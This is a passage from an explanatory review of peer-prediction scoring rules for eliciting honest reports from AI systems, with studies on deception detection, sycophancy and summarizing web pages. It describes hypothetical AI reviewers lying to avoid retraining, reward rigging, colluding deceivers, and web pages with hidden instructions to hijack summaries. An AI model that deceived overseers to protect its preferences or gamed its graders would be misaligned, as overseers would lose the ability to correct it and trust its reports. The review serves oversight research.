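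Feng proves that reports become truthful under Correlated Agreement for one family of learning methods, whose choices depend only on the total reward each strategy has earned. The learner must also meet a condition on how strongly it favours its best strategies. The result covers some standard methods, such as multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards strategies that have earned more. Large neural networks learn differently, although researchers have begun to train language models on peer scores too.

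### Reporters that know their reports will retrain them

In most economic models, a sender's preferences stay the same whatever it reports. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an AI system's actions can change its preferences, and that a system aware of this may want to avoid the change. This gives the reporter a second stake, which can be much larger than the first.

Suppose the overseer asks a reviewer whether it let flaws through in the past. A truthful "yes" raises the chance of retraining by 10 percentage points, and retraining would remove the preference for installation. If the reviewer cares about 1,000 later changes and, by its present preferences, values its influence over each at 10 points, answering truthfully loses it an expected 0.1 × 1,000 × 10 = 1,000 points, a hundred times its stake in a single change. With the same kind of peer score, the scale needed to outweigh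 both stakes rises from 12.2 to about 1,230.

The threat of retraining can also produce honest reports. If lies lead to retraining, a reviewer that wants to keep its preferences will be honest whenever it thinks a lie could be caught. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, because the system pursues high scores to protect some other aim. Such a system has no reason to keep pursuing them once graders can no longer affect what it cares about. An overseer that sees only honest reports can't distinguish this reviewer from one that has no wish to deceive.

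The overseer could promise not to use certain answers for retraining, which would remove the second stake if the reviewer believed the promise. But keeping the promise would take commitment, because the overseer would have to leave alone a problem that the reviewer had just admitted.

Reports can also influence what later training rewards. Suppose the company trains an automated grader on the reviewers' reports and then uses it to train new reviewers. If the current reviewers call flaws harmless, the grader learns to reward new reviewers for doing the same. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters the correct password, so it has a reason to tell the user the password when asking for it.

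The paper calls a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't influence it on average, so the agent can't push the process towards the reward it prefers. The company could get closer to this by training the grader only on changes whose flaws the company knows from another source. But the grader then couldn't learn from the reviewers about flaws that nobody else had found.

The overseer can also commit in advance to how today's reports and checks will affect a system's later permissions and rewards, as in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026). With the software reviewers, this can work even when the overseer doesn't know a reviewer's stake, because the overseer can take away the thing the reviewer wants.

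Suppose the overseer inspects 5% of "safe" reports, catches 80% of the false ones it inspects, and responds to each lie it catches by rejecting the next *n* changes unread. Half of those changes would have been safe and, with honest reporting, installed. A lie gains the reviewer at most *g*, its stake in one change, and loses it 0.05 × 0.8 × *n*/2 × *g* on average. The *g* cancels out, so *n* = 50 is enough. This works only if the reviewer cares as much about those later changes as about the present one. The overseer must also be willing to reject about 25 safe changes whenever it catches a lie, and retraining the reviewer in the meantime could remove the preference that made the threat effective.

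## Peer scoring tested on language models

Researchers have begun to use peer scores to rank and train language models. The rules described earlier compare short reports such as "safe" and "unsafe", so an overseer can count how often two reports match. But language models often answer in paragraphs, and two honest answers rarely match word for word. Most experiments therefore use another language model to measure how closely two texts are related.

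### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give models three roles. The *source* is the model that receives the score. The *target* is another model that answered the same question. The *expert* is a separate model, possibly a much weaker one, that tries to predict the target's answer. The source's score is the amount by which its answer improves that prediction:

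log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P is the expert's probability. Participants take turns as source and target, and each one's scores as a source add up to its total.

In the earlier example of two reviewers with 90% accuracy, a well-informed expert gives each possible report from the target a probability of 0.5 before seeing the source's report. After seeing it, the expert gives a matching report 0.82 and the opposite report 0.18. A match therefore scores ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 and a mismatch scores ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02. If the target is honest, an honest source averages 0.22 and a liar averages −0.75.

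If both reviewers always say "safe", an expert that knows this predicts "safe" with certainty whether or not it sees the source's report. Both reviewers then score 0, so subtracting the expert's original prediction has the same effect as subtracting agreement across different tasks.

For longer answers, the researchers give the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers to each, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They then calculate the probability the expert assigns to the target's actual answer. They repeat this without the source's answers and take the difference. Most of the words in an answer explain its reasoning, so the score depends more on the reasoning than on the conclusion.

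### What the guarantees require

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that participants share a common prior and care only about their scores. Under these assumptions, it is an equilibrium for participants and experts to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. In equilibrium, a source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. The source can't increase this by distorting what it knows. The overseer doesn't need to know the common prior, because the expert supplies the probabilities.

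The second theorem lets participants and experts start from different probabilities, as long as they all come from the same population. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, nobody can then gain more than *ε* by departing from honesty alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × log((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*).

*A* is the number of possible answers. *I* limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and *L* limits how far two parties' probabilities for the same answer can differ. When *L* is 1, those probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 2.7.

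With *I* = *L* = 1, four possible answers, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula requires 1,474 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them, though it also doesn't show that groups this small fail.

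### Training models on peer scores

In their training test, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers used 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to train the model trained on deceptive answers to prefer the high-scoring ones.

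This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's direct ratings of the answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The test was favourable to peer scoring in some ways. Three of the four models that supplied the answers were honest, and the deception came from recent training by the researchers. The researchers also calculated the scores before training the model on them, so the model couldn't search for new answers that fooled the expert. On a Llama model without deception training, peer scores had little effect.

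Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. This tendency can arise in ordinary training. For each true-or-false question, a model produced a group of responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. The score rewarded both surprisingly common answers and accurate predictions.

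Under pressure from a user, the model changed 4% of its answers, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. These results matched those of two methods that train on correct answers and beat those of a third, but took considerably more computation. The reward worked only when it included the score for predictions.

Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four peer-scoring rules. All four have an honest equilibrium, but only the original truth serum and a simpler rule called Peer Truth Serum reduced sycophancy. Both give higher scores to rarer answers, and the researchers conjecture that this matters more than whether honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium. They could not settle the question with four rules and one dataset. If they are right, an overseer can't choose a training reward by its equilibria alone.

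### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer scores can distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. In the main tests, all participants in a group were copies of one model, which had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some were told to be informative and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

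The scores identified deception better when the participants were much larger than the expert, even more than 100 times its size. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often work out the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert relies more on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more.

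Using a smaller expert sometimes made the scoring worse. When one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher 74% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, which is worse than chance, and 80% with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which means the overseer would still need some correct answers.

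Detecting deception is also different from identifying correct answers. In another test, participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters answered questions, and the researchers calculated how each kind of score correlated with correctness:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Consistency score | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
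| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to receive lower peer scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that even good scores correlate weakly with a yes-or-no outcome, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation. Their explanation of why weak experts do better implies that the signal should fade as the expert improves, not reverse. The largest judge also had the best result in the table, so peer scores look most useful when no judge is strong enough to rate the answers directly.

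The correlation between a model's average peer score and its average accuracy varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may share more of their prior beliefs in science and mathematics.

The results also depended on the number of deceivers. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four deceived, but deceivers scored higher when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two deceived, and results were mixed when three did. With this expert, a participant that switched to deception while the others kept their strategies generally lost points, however many of the others were deceiving.

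The deceivers were not told to agree on the same falsehood. Deceivers that did agree would predict each other's answers better, so these figures probably understate what a coalition could achieve. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems only for a participant that deceives alone, and leave guarantees against collusion to future research.

Most of the deception in these experiments came from prompts. For a more realistic check, the researchers used MisleadLM, which learned to mislead people when another team trained it on human feedback. They used Llama 2 7B, the model it was trained from, as its honest counterpart. Weaker experts again did better.

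### Judges that learn from each other's reports

An overseer can also reduce long answers to simple verdicts and score those. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers multiple-choice questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges report on eight questions at a time and receive the determinant score for each pair of judges. The models' weights don't change, but over ten rounds each judge shifts probability towards verdicts that raise its score. A majority vote then decides the final result.

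All four models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared the vote with four other ways of choosing answers. These used how likely the models found an answer, how likely they thought it was to be correct, a combination of the two, and an earlier game that rewards a generator and a judge for agreeing with each other. The table shows the percentage of questions each approach got right:

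| Test | Best of the four other methods | Best single judge beforehand | Vote after peer scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The four other methods also took a majority vote, and on the first three tests two of the judges started out much weaker than the third. The gain on ARC-Challenge falls from 9 points to 4 when the comparison is with the best single judge instead. On GPQA, where each question has four options, even the improved vote did worse than random guessing.

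The judges also may not have become more honest. Chen, Zhu and colleagues define a truthful report as the judge's own verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. On ARC-Challenge, one judge's accuracy rose from 57% to 86% and another's from 60% to 86%, while the judge that started out best went from 83% to 85%. If the weaker judges had been reporting their own verdicts from the start, continuing to do so would have kept their accuracy near 60%. They seem to have learned to report what their peers would say. That is a useful way to pool judgements, but the truthfulness theorem is about judges reporting their own verdicts.

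The theory assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that the judges run separately, but Kim and colleagues found that models can make the same mistakes even when they run separately. The proof that the judges converge on honesty also assumes that they start close to it.

### Web pages that want to be included

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) treats web page authors as reporters. When a search engine uses a language model to summarize several pages, each author wants the summary to draw on their page, so the paper's method, Truthful Text Summarization, uses inclusion as the reward.

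To score a page, a language model summarizes other pages on the same question, splits the summary into single claims, and checks whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. Each page is then scored with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement across different claims. The model writes the final summary using only pages that score above a threshold. Because the claims come from other pages, a page's author can't choose the claims used to score it.

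If a fraction *π* of the claims is true, the expected score of page *i* against page *j* is

2*π*(1 − *π*) × *α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ × *η*ᵢ*η*ⱼ.

Here *α* is the chance that a page takes a position on a claim, and *η* is how much more often it supports true claims than false ones. Two pages that are right 90% of the time and take a position on every claim each have *η* = 0.8. When half of the claims are true, they score 0.32, the same as the two software reviewers. When 95% are true, they score 0.061, barely above the 0.06 threshold the researchers used in most tests.

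In the theory, an author spends *c* on researching a page and gains *v* if the summary includes it. Honest reporting maximizes the expected score, so with enough claims it is the author's best choice for any *v* larger than *c*, and the search engine doesn't need to know the author's stake. But the number of claims needed can be large. Suppose half of the claims are true, all pages have *η* = 0.8, and the search engine wants to deter authors from reversing a quarter of their positions. To keep the possible gain from doing so below 5% of *v*, the researchers' formula requires about 2,600 claims. If the chance of inclusion rises in proportion to the score instead of depending on a threshold, three claims are enough, provided that inclusion is worth enough to cover the author's research. The researchers preferred a threshold because the scores of reliable and unreliable pages were clearly separated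 in practice.

They tested the method on 1,100 Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset and 1,299 questions from another dataset, ClashEval. A language model wrote seven pages for each question. Four were accurate, one was correct but very short, and one was false. The last was also false and contained hidden instructions meant to take over the summary. A smaller test used web pages that people had written for 43 questions, although the researchers added hidden instructions to one page for each question. The table shows how often the summary gave the correct answer:

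| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval | Existing web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize all pages | 25% | 16% | 46% |
| Tell the model to include only majority claims | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| Keep only claims that most pages support | 39% | 38% | 46% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72% | 77% | 66% |

The filter also tends to remove short but correct pages, which averaged 0.039 on Natural Questions. Among the existing web pages, false ones averaged 0.047 and accurate ones between 0.049 and 0.065, so their scores barely differed. The pages with hidden instructions scored much lower, at 0.021.

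In another test, four pages contradicted every claim regardless of its content. A rule that rewarded agreement with the majority gave these pages scores of about 0.93, while the accurate pages scored below zero. Under Truthful Text Summarization, the four pages scored almost zero and the accurate ones about 0.03. The summary was correct for 74% of questions, compared with 10% under the majority rule. The researchers had lowered the threshold to 0.01 for this test. At 0.06, the average accurate page would have failed too, so the right threshold depends on how many of the other pages are uninformative.

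Pages that repeat the same false story are harder to catch because their positions do predict each other. Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten pages make a claim and one contradicts it, their score gives no reason to believe the dissenting page. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a language model as a critic to judge whether two texts appear to come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score is the share of matched pairs that the critic labels "same source", minus the share of mismatched pairs that it wrongly gives that label. If it labels 90% of matched pairs and 20% of mismatched pairs "same source", the score is 0.7.

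This score is a lower bound on a form of mutual information that can't exceed 1. Using a bounded measure avoids a problem with estimating Shannon's mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo prove that when nobody knows the distribution of responses in advance, the largest lower bound a sample can reliably establish on Shannon's measure grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so each further unit requires many times more data.

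The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write translations, summaries and peer reviews for ten datasets, with about 30 prompts per dataset. Some prompts asked for faithful work and others for distorted or lazy work. For each dataset, they calculated the probability that a pair of faithful texts would score higher than a pair with one faithful and one distorted or lazy text. This probability averaged 0.73 with the critic, where 0.5 is chance. When the same model rated quality directly and could see the original material, the average was 0.66, even after the researchers combined many ratings of each text. For peer reviews, the figure with the critic was only 0.54.

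Direct ratings could be badly wrong. For news articles, the judge gave invented conspiracy stories an average score of 0.70 and summaries written by people 0.23, although it could see the original article. The critic barely distinguished the two, scoring the stories 0.62 and the summaries 0.64. For peer reviews, the judge gave 0.89 to reviews that misrepresented a paper's results and 0.82 to reviews by real scientists. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the distorted reviews and the faithful ones they were paired with, so a shared style may have raised the distorted reviews' scores.

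Robertson and Koyejo also altered the texts, for example by changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting repeated patterns. On summaries of Reddit posts, the critic's figure fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge's fell from 0.66 to as low as 0.54. These changes affect only the surface of a text. They did not test a writer that deliberately packs in details from the source to raise its score, and they warn that their measure reflects shared information rather than correctness.

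### What the tests count as truth

The theory behind these methods usually defines honesty by what the reporter knows or believes, while the experiments often measure whether the report is correct. These differ when a model honestly reports a false belief. The software reviewers also want the overseer to reach a particular decision, and none of the tests included a reporter like that.

| Study | Honest report in the theory | What the tests measured | Reporter's stake in the decision |
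|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | The model's own answer | Correct answers, and whether the model had been told to deceive | None |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | The judge's own verdict | Correct answers | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | What the author learned about each claim | Correct answers in the summary | Inclusion, in the theory |
| Robertson and Koyejo | A report that keeps the information in the source | Whether the prompt asked for faithful work | None |
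| Mytsyk and colleagues | The model's own belief | Correct answers, and changes under pressure | None, though the model tended to please the user |

Jiang and colleagues come closest, but the page authors in their setup want readers to see the page and don't mind what the summary tells them. An advertiser that wants readers to believe a false claim gains little if the summary includes an honest version of its page. The experiments also used fixed pages, so no author responded to the reward. Robertson and Koyejo scored fixed texts too. These experiments show whether a score ranks honest text above dishonest text. A good incentive needs that ranking, but the experiments don't show that reporters would respond to the score.

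A stake in the outcome would also matter under Qiu and colleagues' score. If both software reviewers always say "safe", they score 0 and get every change installed, whereas if both are honest they average 0.22 and get 41% of changes installed. If each installed change is worth *g* to a reviewer, they do better by being honest only if the overseer multiplies the score by at least 2.7*g*. No experiment has tested whether a model with a preference of its own would respond to such a reward.

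The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues used participants with at most 27 billion parameters in their deception tests, and used a 405-billion-parameter model only to check that larger models receive higher scores. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models, and Robertson and Koyejo relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, which came out in 2024. Mytsyk and colleagues' later experiment tests a different rule, so it doesn't show whether weak experts would still detect deception by today's strongest models. Such models might be able to work out what a weak expert will predict and tailor their answers to that prediction.
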